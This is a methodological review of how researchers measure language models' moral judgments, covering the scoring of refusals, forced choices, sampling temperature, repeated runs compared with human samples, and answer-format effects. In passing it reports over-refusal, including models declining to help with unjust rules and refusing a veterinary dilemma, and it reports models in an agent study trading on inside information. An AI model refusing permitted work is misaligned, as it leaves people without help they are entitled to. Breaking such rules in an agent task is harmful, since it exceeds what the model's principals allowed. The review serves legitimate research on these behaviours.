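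The support for dropping neutral answers is weaker on moral items. Mahajan and colleagues justify the practice by citing survey methodology, in particular a 1991 article by Jon Krosnick on how respondents cope with demanding questions. A person who picks "don't know" may be saving effort, so the researcher loses little by ignoring the answer. That reasoning applies poorly to a model that writes several paragraphs about both sides. It also covers only some non-answers. Mahajan's team used another model to sort the replies into the four answers on offer (either option, "equal" or "depends"), so an outright refusal had no category.

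### Is a refusal a moral verdict?

If a model in charge of the trolley refuses to answer, the trolley carries on and five people die. Scoring a refusal as inaction therefore makes sense in a study of what would happen if the model made the decision. It makes much less sense in a study of what the model judges to be right, because the model may be declining to discuss the question rather than rejecting the act.

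Models often give moral reasons when they refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted refusals by the reason stated, using requests that models mostly turned down. About 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, and most of the rest cited a policy. The shares varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. A model that objects on ethical grounds to answering a request also doesn't necessarily object to the act in a moral dilemma, such as diverting a trolley.

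Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, offer more direct evidence that a model's refusals can differ from its moral judgments. They asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that admitted a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with the reason the rule did not deserve compliance but still declined to help. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that, inside open-weight models, the signals for refusing and for judging an act wrong point in largely different directions, though the result was less clear for Qwen. Neither study used survey items, and a request for help gives a model more reason to refuse than a question about a trolley problem does. Still, researchers who score refusals as moral rejection need evidence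 for doing so, and these results are evidence against it.

Scoring refusals as inaction can also create an omission bias. In the mirror framing that Lee and colleagues used, "no" means inaction in both frames, and a respondent who cares only about the outcome answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. Suppose a model follows this pattern but refuses 30% of the time in each frame. The second frame is still scored as all "no", but the first is now scored as 30% "no". The model appears to have a 30% omission bias, although the answers it gave show no preference for inaction.

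Scoring refusals at the midpoint avoids taking a side, but it treats them as balanced opinions. Scherrer and colleagues did this only for scenarios without any valid reply, where they recorded a probability of one half. A model that always refuses then gets the same score as one that endorses each action half of the time, and both match human responses exactly if people are evenly divided.

### Making the model choose

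The other approach is to get an answer from the model anyway. Röttger and colleagues first showed models the four options without insisting on a choice. Two versions of GPT-4, one version of GPT-3.5 and the small open model Zephyr gave no valid answers, and the other version of GPT-3.5 gave one. The most compliant model, from Mistral, answered 75.8% of the statements. Of 12 earlier studies that gave language models the same questionnaire, 10 had prompted them to pick an option, so their results described models under an instruction that greatly changed their behaviour.

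The team then added four increasingly forceful instructions. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the statements, and the Mistral model to all of them, but the GPT-4 versions still gave almost no valid answers. Llama 2 models followed plain instructions to choose but stopped answering when the prompt used emotional pressure.

This experiment shows that insisting on an answer changes whether a model answers, but not whether it changes the side the model takes, because a model that gave no valid answers before has no earlier side to compare with. Evidence about sides comes from a later experiment, in which GPT-3.5 and Mistral wrote freely, for example in a blog post, but still had to take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when given printed options and mostly disagreed when writing freely. No statement changed in the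 opposite direction. The printed options may have encouraged agreement, or the writing task may have encouraged disagreement. In either case, a reader who saw only the forced multiple-choice answers would have wrongly predicted the model's written stance on about a third of the statements.

Those models are old and the statements were political, but many of the newer models that Mahajan and colleagues tested also stopped taking sides in moral dilemmas once they had neutral options. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that refusals also depend on the topic. When the prompt did not insist on an answer, Llama 2 13B refused to judge how offensive a text was in 74% of cases, and Gemma 2 9B refused in 40%. Stricter prompts generally reduced refusals, but they had less effect on judgments of politeness and almost none when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

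Some instructions also change the question. Andric framed the altruism scenarios as advice to a friend partly to reduce hedging, but such advice may differ from what the model would call right in general.

Asking again only after a refusal interferes less because it leaves most replies unchanged. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) did this with ChatGPT 4 and Claude Sonnet in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*. Using the ordinary chat websites with default settings, they gave the models 12 moral scenarios from their group's earlier studies, with the same wording, options and rating scales that Iranian bilinguals had seen. When a model occasionally replied that, as an AI, it had no moral preferences, the researchers sent a standard follow-up asking it to choose from the options.

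Keeping the original wording removes a common objection to such comparisons, that the models and the people answered different questions. But Barabadi's team does not report how many answers needed a follow-up, or on which scenarios. If the follow-ups were mainly for the footbridge dilemma, which asks whether to push a man to his death to save others, then the models' "no" is a second answer, given after a request that the human participants presumably did not get. Once follow-ups have filled every gap, the data look complete, and readers cannot see the initial refusals unless the researcher reports them separately.

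The yes/no results are also weak evidence because the study records only one answer per model for each of four dilemmas. Both models said "no" to all four, which the paper lists as 100%, next to 63% to 86% for the people who answered in Persian. A model that said "no" as often as these people did would still answer "no" to all four about 27% of the time.

Barabadi and colleagues acknowledge that the order and labels of the options could have influenced the models, and they describe a supplementary check in which they reordered the options. However, the table they cite for this check compares model versions. ChatGPT 4 and 5 made the same choice in 82.4% of cases, and Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 did so in 70.6%. These figures give some idea of how much a newer version would change the findings, but not of whether the order of the options affected the answers.

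Rating each option separately lets a model reject all of them and still give valid answers, as one scenario in the same study shows. The head of a company can hand an employee over to smugglers, shoot the employee, or do nothing and risk everyone's death. ChatGPT rated these options 2, 1 and 1 on a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). In a forced choice, a model that rejects every option must either name one it considers wrong or refuse. Because the survey asked for ratings instead, ChatGPT gave three valid answers, and its rating for doing nothing can be compared with people's ratings, 60.3% of which were also the lowest possible.

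Using first-token probabilities removes refusals from the data. Suppose a model puts 97% of its probability on words that begin a refusal, 2% on "yes" and 1% on "no". After "yes" and "no" are rescaled to total 100%, the model endorses the sacrifice with a probability of 67%, based on only 3% of the original probability. Wang and colleagues warn that this method is least reliable where refusals are likely, and *Look at the Text* reached the same conclusion about sensitive topics. A researcher can at least report the total probability on the answer symbols (3% here), much like a valid-response rate.

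### When refusals cluster

Dropping refusals is safest when they are spread evenly across dilemmas. In a hypothetical survey of 20 dilemmas, half mild and half severe, people endorse the sacrifice 70% of the time in the mild ones and 30% in the severe ones, for an average of 50%. A model has the same rates when it answers, but it refuses 80% of the time on severe dilemmas and never on mild ones. With 100 runs per dilemma, it gives 1,000 valid answers to the mild dilemmas (700 endorsements) and 200 to the severe ones (60 endorsements). Pooling these answers gives an endorsement rate of 63% (760 of 1,200). The model looks 13 points more utilitarian than people because its refusals removed most of its answers to the severe dilemmas, where endorsement is less common.

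Averaging within each dilemma first would bring the model's result back to 50%. This method does not help if the model refuses mainly in runs where it would otherwise have rejected the sacrifice, because the remaining answers don't show that tendency. It also fails if a model never answers some dilemmas, in which case the researcher can compare the model with people only on the others.

In Huang's data, only 4.3% of the trials carried a refusal flag, but the vast majority of those flags were on two versions of one veterinary dilemma, and some models refused it every time. The table shows the share of planned replies that the program could read as an answer.

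| Model and reasoning setting | Ratings, veterinary dilemma | Ratings, other 18 dilemmas | Yes/no answers, other 18 dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 0% | 99.9% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, fixed budget | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5, none | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, all three settings | 100% | 100% | 100% |
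| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, high | 97% | 95% | 87% |

The severity of the harm doesn't explain this pattern very well, because the same Claude models readily rated dilemmas about assisted suicide and about sacrificing people. Sonnet 4.6 refused the veterinary dilemma with reasoning off, but answered it with a fixed reasoning budget and also in an earlier round of data collection.

The last column shows a different problem. Almost all of Sonnet 4.5's ratings were readable, but the program could not use 19% of its yes/no answers to the same dilemmas. Refusals explain little of this loss. The loss had a large effect because Huang's test requires readable answers to all four versions of a question (two wordings in two orders). If each reply independently has a 0.81 probability of being readable, the probability that all four are readable is $0.81^4$, or 43%, which is the share of complete sets that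 remained. For Sonnet 4.6 with maximum reasoning, the same calculation gives 18%, but 31% of sets were complete. The unreadable replies must have been concentrated in certain sets, so they were not random either.

A model can also decline to choose as often as people do, but on different items. *Who Gets the Kidney?* trained four small models on human decisions that included coin flips between patients. After training, the models chose the coin flip in a substantial share of cases, though none had chosen it before. But in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient, and the models did not choose it in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

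A single valid-response rate for a whole study would hide most of these differences. Readers need the rate for each model, item and format, counted before any follow-up, and a breakdown of the non-answers by kind. In the Moral Machine replication, for example, GPT-4 picked neither case in about 8% of trials, so its share of choices for Case 2 could be from 59% to 67%.

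## What does sampling temperature change, and can repeated runs stand in for people?

Even a model that always picks a valid option may pick a different one each time it gets the same question. Sampling temperature controls how often its answer varies. Researchers sometimes ask a model the same question hundreds of times and compare the percentages with those from hundreds of people. The result then depends on temperature, a setting with no moral content, and the comparison treats repeated runs of one model as if they were different people.

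### What the setting does to an answer

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every possible token $i$ a raw score $z_i$. The temperature $T$ determines how these scores become probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, so likely tokens become likelier, while a temperature above 1 narrows them. With only two possible answers, of which one has probability $p$ at temperature 1, the formula simplifies to a rule about odds:

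$$\frac{p(T)}{1-p(T)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a model has to say whether diverting the trolley is permissible, and at temperature 1 it answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds of "yes" from 7:3 to 49:9, which changes the probabilities to 0.84 and 0.16. The table compares this model with a human sample in which 70% say yes.

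| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" | Gap from people | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 10 points | yes |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 points | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 14 points | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 29 points | yes |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 30 points | yes |

A researcher who compares percentages would find a perfect match at temperature 1 and a large mismatch near 0, while one who compares majority choices would find a match at both temperatures. Lowering the temperature can also bring the model's percentage closer to people's. If 95% of people had said yes, the gap would be 25 points at temperature 1 and 5 points near 0.

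Changing the temperature can also shift the average rating. The model in the earlier example puts 60% of its probability on a rating of 2 and 40% on 6 at temperature 1. Its average rating is 3.6 at temperature 1, 3.2 at 0.5, and 2 near 0.

Temperature can also change the majority answer, because the formula applies to tokens rather than to answers. For example, a model at temperature 1 might start its reply with "Yes" 40% of the time, "No" 35% and "Never" 25%. It then rejects the act in 60% of runs, but near temperature 0 it always says "Yes", the most likely first word. The majority answer can also change when a model reasons first, since temperature then affects every token of the reasoning. Temperature is also distinct from how decisively a model turns its moral stance into a choice, as Huang confirmed with two open models.

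### Experiments that change only the temperature

Few studies of moral items have varied temperature alone, and some of those report only that it made little difference. The most detailed test comes from Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They had 15 models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as each of 100 personas (short character descriptions). They measured how much a model's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, varied when it answered the same question repeatedly as the same persona, and how much its average rating varied between personas.

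Costa and colleagues applied the temperature formula to the first-token probabilities of five OpenAI models to calculate the spread of answers across repeated runs and between personas at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3. They also sampled 50 answers per question from the smallest models at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and these agreed well with the calculations. The spread across repeats grew quickly with temperature, while the spread between personas changed much less.

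Their main comparison of all 15 models used a temperature of 0.1. The table shows their scores for five of the models, converted to standard deviations.

| Model, at temperature 0.1 | Spread across repeats as one persona | Spread between personas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

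At the same temperature, DeepSeek V3's answers varied about 33 times as much across repeats as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so using one temperature for every model does not make them equally variable. Costa and colleagues attribute the difference to the training that companies do after a model has learned to predict text, because models from the same company had similar scores. Some of the difference could also come from how each provider applies the temperature setting.

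Other studies mostly found that temperature had small effects. Marraffini and colleagues ran the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale at temperature 0.5 and mention in a footnote that using 0 made no relevant difference. *EMNLP* (2025), which profiles the moral reasoning of models in the role of a teacher, calls the effect modest. On cultural-value questions, Didenko and colleagues found no significant difference between temperature 0 and the vendors' recommended settings for any of 11 models. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B ranked 15 countries at six temperatures. Countries moved an average of at most about half a place from their ranks at temperature 1.

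These results are less reassuring for studies that compare percentages, because the share of a rare answer can change severalfold while rankings and averages stay nearly the same. If a model gives an answer 10% of the time at temperature 1, the formula predicts that it will give that answer 1.2% of the time at temperature 0.5.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) measured a rate of this kind, although in an agent scenario rather than a survey. Seven models had the chance to trade on inside information, with 300 runs at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. Three models refused at every temperature. For DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, the violation rate rose about tenfold or more as temperature increased. The largest change for any model was 48 percentage points.

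The study also repeated the 300 runs six times without changing the temperature, and the rates varied by 3 to 10 points. Chance could produce differences of this size when a model violates the rule about half the time. But if token sampling were the only source of randomness, the differences should have shrunk at lower temperatures, and they did not. Running a study at temperature 0 therefore does not guarantee the same result twice.

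### When the researcher cannot set the temperature

Some providers do not let researchers choose the temperature of the models they host. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compares models' emotion ratings with cultural norms, one OpenAI reasoning model accepted only its default temperature. The other models accepted temperatures up to 2.0. Higher temperatures had little effect on their scores but made them add irrelevant text and depart from the requested answer format more often, which can lower the share of valid responses.

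Chat websites usually do not show the temperature, so results collected there, like those of Barabadi and colleagues, describe each model at an unknown setting. Two models with the same underlying probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two answers would appear to disagree by 14 points if one company used a temperature of 1 and the other 0.5.

With token probabilities, a researcher could solve this problem by using the formula to calculate the answers at any temperature. But many providers withhold these probabilities. Scherrer and colleagues could not get them for GPT-4 or Claude in 2023, which is one reason they estimated each model's probabilities from repeated answers at temperature 1.

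### A thousand runs of one respondent

Scherrer and colleagues treat each model as a single respondent, and use the repeated answers to estimate how likely that respondent is to choose each action. This is a sound use of repeated runs. If a model says yes with probability $p$, the standard error of the percentage from $n$ independent runs is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p$ = 0.7 and 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. The researcher then knows quite precisely how this model answers this prompt at this temperature. But the standard error does not measure how much people differ, just as asking one person the same question 1,000 times would not show how other people would answer it.

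Suppose that of 100 people, 70 are convinced that diverting the trolley is permissible and 30 are convinced that it is not. A model that says yes in 70% of its runs produces the same percentage in a different way. If the researcher asked everyone again, nearly all of the people would repeat their answer. Two runs of the model would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The variance in people's answers has two parts:

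$$\sigma^2_{\text{people}} = \sigma^2_{\text{between persons}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a person}}$$

Repeated runs of one prompt correspond only to how one person's answers would vary from one occasion to another, not to differences between people, which include moral disagreement.

Researchers can try to reproduce the differences between people by giving each run a different persona. Costa and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings varied about 80 times as much between personas as across repeats. But a persona may not change the answers in the way the corresponding human trait would.

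According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), this approach assumes that the model's answer is a random draw from the people who fit the description. If that were true, the description would predict the model's answers about as well as it predicts people's, and simulated people would differ from one another in as many ways as real people do. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated samples matched human averages but had too little variance, and gave different results when researchers related the answers to respondents' characteristics.

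A wide spread in a model's answers is not evidence of human-like variety either. Marraffini and colleagues found that 28 of the 30 standard deviations for models were larger than the human ones, but a model can get a large standard deviation in their study by giving contradictory answers when the scale is reversed.

More runs also cannot correct a wrong average. In *Synthetic social data* (2025), which used general survey questions, one randomly chosen person's answer was closer to the population average than the models' average was in 47.5% of cases. With two people, this rose to 60.8%.

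### Near-unanimous answers from GPT-3.5

The best-known experiment on this problem, *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest because it used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu gave the model 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of people. They ran each study about 1,000 times at the default temperature of 1 and expected enough variation for the usual statistical analyses.

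In six of the 14 studies, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to a central question in at least 99% of runs, so the planned analysis was impossible. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of opinion as if they had one correct answer. In the other eight studies, three of the original findings replicated with GPT-3.5 and four with the people in Many Labs 2.

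One of the three was the less-is-better effect, in which an expensive scarf seems a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even though the coat costs more. GPT-3.5's effect size was 9.25, against 0.78 for people. This measure divides the difference between two average ratings by the spread of the ratings, so low variation can inflate it. If GPT-3.5's averages differed by as much as people's did, but its ratings had about a twelfth of the spread, that would explain the gap.

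Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options for each of the six studies with uniform answers. The table gives some of the results.

| Answer | People in Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5, original order | GPT-3.5, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five is permissible | 17% | 0% | under 1% |
| Describes itself as conservative | 23% | over 99% | 0% |
| Prefers a certain kiss from a film star to a certain $50 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
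| Prefers a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of the $50 | 47% | 100% | 54% |
| A chairman deserves the most blame for a harmful side effect | 49% | 100% | 94% |
| A chairman deserves the most praise for a helpful side effect | 1% | over 99% | 4% |

On the first question, GPT-3.5's majority answer matched people's, but the share of runs giving that answer differed from the share of people by 17 points. Its answers varied more on diverting the trolley, which it called permissible in 36% of runs.

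Six of the nine uniform answers stayed the same when the options were reversed. Political self-description changed most, from 99.6% "strongly conservative" to 99.3% "strongly liberal". In both versions the model had picked the last option on the list. Pooling the two orders, as a counterbalanced study would, produces a sample that is half strongly liberal and half strongly conservative. The order of the options alone creates this split, which looks like a divided population.

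GPT's self-reported politics also had little relation to the moral ratings that followed. When rating how relevant purity is to right and wrong, self-described GPT liberals averaged 2.88 and GPT conservatives 3.07, while human liberals averaged 1.44 and human conservatives 2.88. For authority, the gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.02 points for GPT and 0.93 for people. Variation was not low everywhere, though, as the GPT liberals' purity scores had a standard deviation of 1.08, slightly more than the 0.94 for human liberals.

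Park and colleagues tested whether the model was unanimous about the man and the trolley because the prompt lacked personal details. They had the model answer as people with random combinations of characteristics, such as a Black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree. All 982 runs still said that pushing the man was impermissible. This result covers only one dilemma and one old model, and personas clearly change the questionnaire ratings of newer models.

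Park and colleagues suggest that the uniform answers could come from the training data, from later fine-tuning, or from changes that OpenAI made to the inputs or outputs. Their experiment cannot distinguish among these explanations.

A higher temperature would not have solved the problem. If a model's probability of calling the push permissible were 0.1%, it would need a temperature of about 4.4 to reach the human 17%. At that setting, its 70% probability on another dilemma would fall to 55%, so a temperature that matches people on one item can create a mismatch on another. With two possible answers, changing the temperature never moves a probability across 50%. If the model gives the higher probability to the answer most people reject, no temperature can make it match them.

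### Asking the model how people would answer

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) collected ratings of 144 short moral scenarios from 727 Americans, on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half of the scenarios came from earlier research, and the other half were rewritten versions with a different moral meaning. In one test, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B each rated every scenario 500 times at temperature 1. In the other, at temperature 0, the models were asked directly for the spread of answers a sample of people would give. They gave either the percentage choosing each rating or the average and standard deviation. The researchers turned the average and standard deviation into a bell-shaped distribution cut off at the ends of the scale.

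One of their measures of fit is the total variation distance. If $h_k$ is the share of people who choose rating $k$ and $m_k$ is the model's share, it is

$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |h_k - m_k|$$

This is the share of the model's answers that would have to move to another rating to reproduce the human distribution. A second measure, the earth mover's distance, also counts how far along the scale they would have to move. Lower values mean a closer match on both measures.

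| Method | TVD, average of four models | Earth mover's distance, average of four models | TVD, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 repeated runs | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| Stated average and standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Stated average, standard deviation and shape | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Stated percentages | 0.42 | 1.32 | 0.27 |
| Mixture of the percentages and the bell-shaped distribution | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

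Repeated runs matched people's answers about as poorly as a single fixed answer might. If 40% of people choose the most popular rating, a model that always gives that rating has a distance of 0.6. Asking models to state percentages halved GPT-5's distance but worked poorly for the weaker models. Qwen gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Measured by earth mover's distance, stated percentages were slightly worse on average than repeated runs.

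However, the prompt for the repeated runs asked how ethical the scenario was, which invites the model's own opinion, while the other prompts asked how people would answer. A model could rate an act as clearly wrong and also correctly predict that a fifth of people accept it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changing the question rather than from a better way of measuring the spread.

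The second part of the study avoids most of this problem. It used 36 questions about family and gender roles from a survey in 32 countries. The prompt for the repeated runs told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, so both methods concerned people's answers. With all countries pooled, GPT-4.1's distance was 0.52 with repeated runs and 0.13 with stated percentages, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 0.55 and 0.24. Giving Llama real participants' demographic details produced a distance of 0.37. These models were evidently much better at describing human disagreement than at reproducing it one answer at a time. The survey data came out after both models were trained, although earlier rounds of the survey may have helped them.

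A model that predicts a group's answers well may still predict its individual members' answers poorly. When Llama received a participant's details, its answers correlated with that person's at only .28. The models' estimates of how much people disagree about a moral scenario were also only moderately accurate. GPT-5's stated standard deviations correlated with the actual ones at .53.

This kind of prompt suits a researcher who wants to forecast a human survey, but it does not reveal the model's own moral judgments.

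Dillion and colleagues also examined whether some mismatches arise because people do not understand the scenario. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* had reworded 30 scenarios and found that models agreed with people less on the new versions, one of which described someone who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". When Dillion's team asked people how confusing such items were, the reworded versions scored 2.70, against 1.45 for the originals. People's moral ratings of the reworded versions also varied more, with an average standard deviation of 1.66 against 1.30. Part of that variation presumably came from people reading the same sentence differently, and a model that matched it would be reproducing confusion rather than moral disagreement.

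The models' average error was 1.08 points larger on those reworded scenarios than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced the difference to 0.63 points, and also adjusting for how much people's ratings varied reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. With only 30 pairs, the data are compatible with any difference from −0.21 to 1.08, so they don't show that the difference disappeared. The second adjustment may also remove too much, because people's ratings vary on difficult moral questions as well as on badly worded ones.

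Dillion's own rewritten scenarios were clearer, with a confusion score of 1.58, and the models' errors on them were not reliably larger than on the originals. GPT-5's estimates of how confusing people would find the scenarios correlated with people's ratings at .81, compared with .31 for GPT-3.5.

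## When does format make a model look more or less like people than it is?

When format shifts a model's answers, whether the model looks more human depends on where people's answers lie. A model whose answers move toward the middle of a scale will resemble people on items where people are moderate and differ from them elsewhere. Andersen and Dichas gave six models the Norwegian Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and their results show how easily a near-human score can arise this way.

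### Near-human scores from flat answers

Andersen and Dichas reduce a model's five foundation scores to one number, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the Norwegian average:

$$d^2 = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of the model's scores, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the list of human averages, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much people vary on each foundation and how the foundations vary together. A gap between the model and the human average counts for less if people differ a lot on that foundation, or if the gap follows a pattern common among people. For example, Norwegians' care and fairness scores have a correlation of 0.61. On these two foundations alone, a model one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of 2/(1 + 0.61), or 1.2. A model one standard deviation above average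 on care and one below on fairness, a rare combination in people, has a distance of 2/(1 − 0.61), or 5.1.

A distance of 0 means that a model matches the average exactly, not that it resembles an individual person. When each person in a sample is compared with the sample's average, the mean squared distance equals the number of scores, which is 5 here. A model with a squared distance of 5 is therefore as far from the average as individual Norwegians typically are.

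To pass the attention check, a respondent must answer 3 or lower to the control item with an obviously low answer and 4 or higher to the one with an obviously high answer. Andersen and Dichas used first-token probabilities to calculate each model's chance of passing both, and required at least 92.2%, the share of people who pass. Two Norwegian models and the smallest Qwen model failed. Any threshold between 37.2% and 93.8% would give the same result in the conditions with one item per prompt, because no model fell in that range. Picking digits at random would give a 25% chance of passing. The three failing models still had only a 17% to 33% chance when the prompt described a Norwegian respondent.

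These models still had averages close to the human ones. The reason is easier to see with someone who answers 4 to every question and so scores 24 on all five foundations. The table lists this respondent alongside the models, using the study's human averages, standard deviations and correlations.

| Respondent | Squared distance from the Norwegian average |
|---|---|
| Always answers 4 (calculated) | 2.0 |
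| Gemma 4, reversed scale | 2.80 |
| Qwen3-14B, reversed scale | 4.42 |
| Always answers 5 (calculated) | 4.7 |
| Individual Norwegians, on average (calculated) | 5 |
| Gemma 4, original scale | 5.42 |
| Always answers 3 (calculated) | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, original scale | 8.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, original scale | 11.59 |

A respondent who always answers 4 comes closer to the Norwegian average than any model that passed the attention check, because all five human averages lie within one standard deviation of 24, that respondent's score on every foundation. Distance from the human average therefore can't distinguish a human-like moral profile from no profile. Ranking the foundations by score does, because identical answers produce no ranking, while Gemma 4 scores care and fairness about 11 points above the other three, compared with 5 for Norwegians.

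The table also makes the effect of describing a Norwegian respondent harder to interpret. The description reduced Gemma 4's distance from 3.65 (averaged over the two scale directions) to 2.05, about what it would get by answering 4 to every item. Gemma 4 kept passing the attention check, so it was still reading the items. But the description mentioned a moderate moral outlook, so some of the improvement could come from milder answers in general.

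### The same questions with the scale reversed

Reversing the scale, which changed only the labels on the digits, cut Gemma 4's distance from 5.42 to 2.80 and Qwen3-14B's from 8.98 to 4.42. Gemma 4 therefore appears slightly further from the centre than a typical Norwegian on the original scale, but much closer on the reversed one.

Andersen and Dichas say they cannot tell which direction is closer to a model's real profile, so they average the two profiles and report the result's distance from people, which is 3.65 for Gemma 4 and 6.26 for Qwen3-14B. Both values are lower than the averages of the two separate distances (4.11 and 6.70). With this measure, the averaged profile can never be further from people than the two runs are on average, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel.

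Qwen3-8B had a 99% chance of passing the attention check with the original scale and about a 30% chance with the reversed one. A study that used only the original scale would have classified the model as attentive. Andersen and Dichas take the drop as a sign that the model responds to the digits and not to the words beside them. But a model that did this consistently would fail the reversed check almost every time. A 30% pass rate is closer to guessing, so the reversed labels may have disrupted the model's answers rather than had no effect on them.

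### Do people shift in the same way?

If a change in format moved people's and models' answers by the same amount in the same direction, it would not affect the comparison between them. Early evidence indicated that it moves them differently. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions in 2024 and found that the models generally did not reproduce human response biases. Training on human feedback made models less sensitive to changes that bias people and more sensitive to changes that don't. The same paper reports that Braun, in 2025, tested 37,975 question variations about legal texts and found that models leaned towards "no" in English, whereas people lean towards agreement.

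Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put 62 questions from the World Values Survey to nine models, including some on whether acts are morally justifiable. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold, the latter for Llama 3.1 8B. People reading a list tend to do the opposite. Position may not be the only cause. If the options were renumbered when the list was reversed, a preference for high numbers would have the same effect. The paper's general description renumbers them, but its printed example keeps each option's original number.

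When people favor the first option in a list and a model favors the last, the format can create a difference between their answers or hide a real one. For example, a researcher might list "acceptable" first and "unacceptable" second, and the list might add 5 percentage points to the first option for people and 5 to the last option for the model. The survey would then show a 10-point gap if the two would otherwise agree, and no gap if the model would otherwise choose "acceptable" 10 points more often than people.

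| Share answering "acceptable" (invented) | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same opinion, order balanced | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Same opinion, "acceptable" first | 55% | 45% | 10 |
| Different opinions, order balanced | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Different opinions, "acceptable" first | 45% | 45% | 0 |

Most of the evidence suggests that format shifts models' answers more than people's. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, reversing the answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper describes order effects in people as generally modest. For comparison, Khan and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.114 between countries in human answers to a different set of survey questions. On moral items, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* cites a 2024 study by Garcia and colleagues in which the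 framing of a scenario shifted models' judgments more than people's. Cheung's team gave reworded dilemmas to both people and models and also found larger yes–no gaps in the models.

Some of the apparent difference between models and people may come from comparing a single respondent with a crowd. Suppose that on every item 10% of people have no opinion and pick the last option printed. Reversing the options then moves the human percentage by 10 points on each item. A model with the same habit and no opinion on 10% of the items would flip its answer on those items and keep it on the rest, which also averages 10 points. On single items the model will look more erratic than the crowd, even though the habit is equally common in both.

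Rupprecht and colleagues use a similarly strict main measure of robustness. They asked each question 25 times and called the answers fully robust only if the distribution was identical before and after a change. With the options reversed, Gemini 1.5 Pro met this standard on 69% of the questions and the smallest Llama model on none. But a model that randomly chooses one answer with 70% probability and another with 30% would produce the same split in two sets of 25 answers only about one time in eight, even if the question stayed the same.

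Pooling also complicates the comparison of moral rankings. Wasson and colleagues cite a human experiment in which people's choices between moral vignettes fitted consistent rankings, but the researchers had to pool repeated trials to estimate how likely people were to make each choice. Most of the models also had consistent rankings once their answers were pooled. Wasson and colleagues also note that framing and order can reverse people's moral choices.

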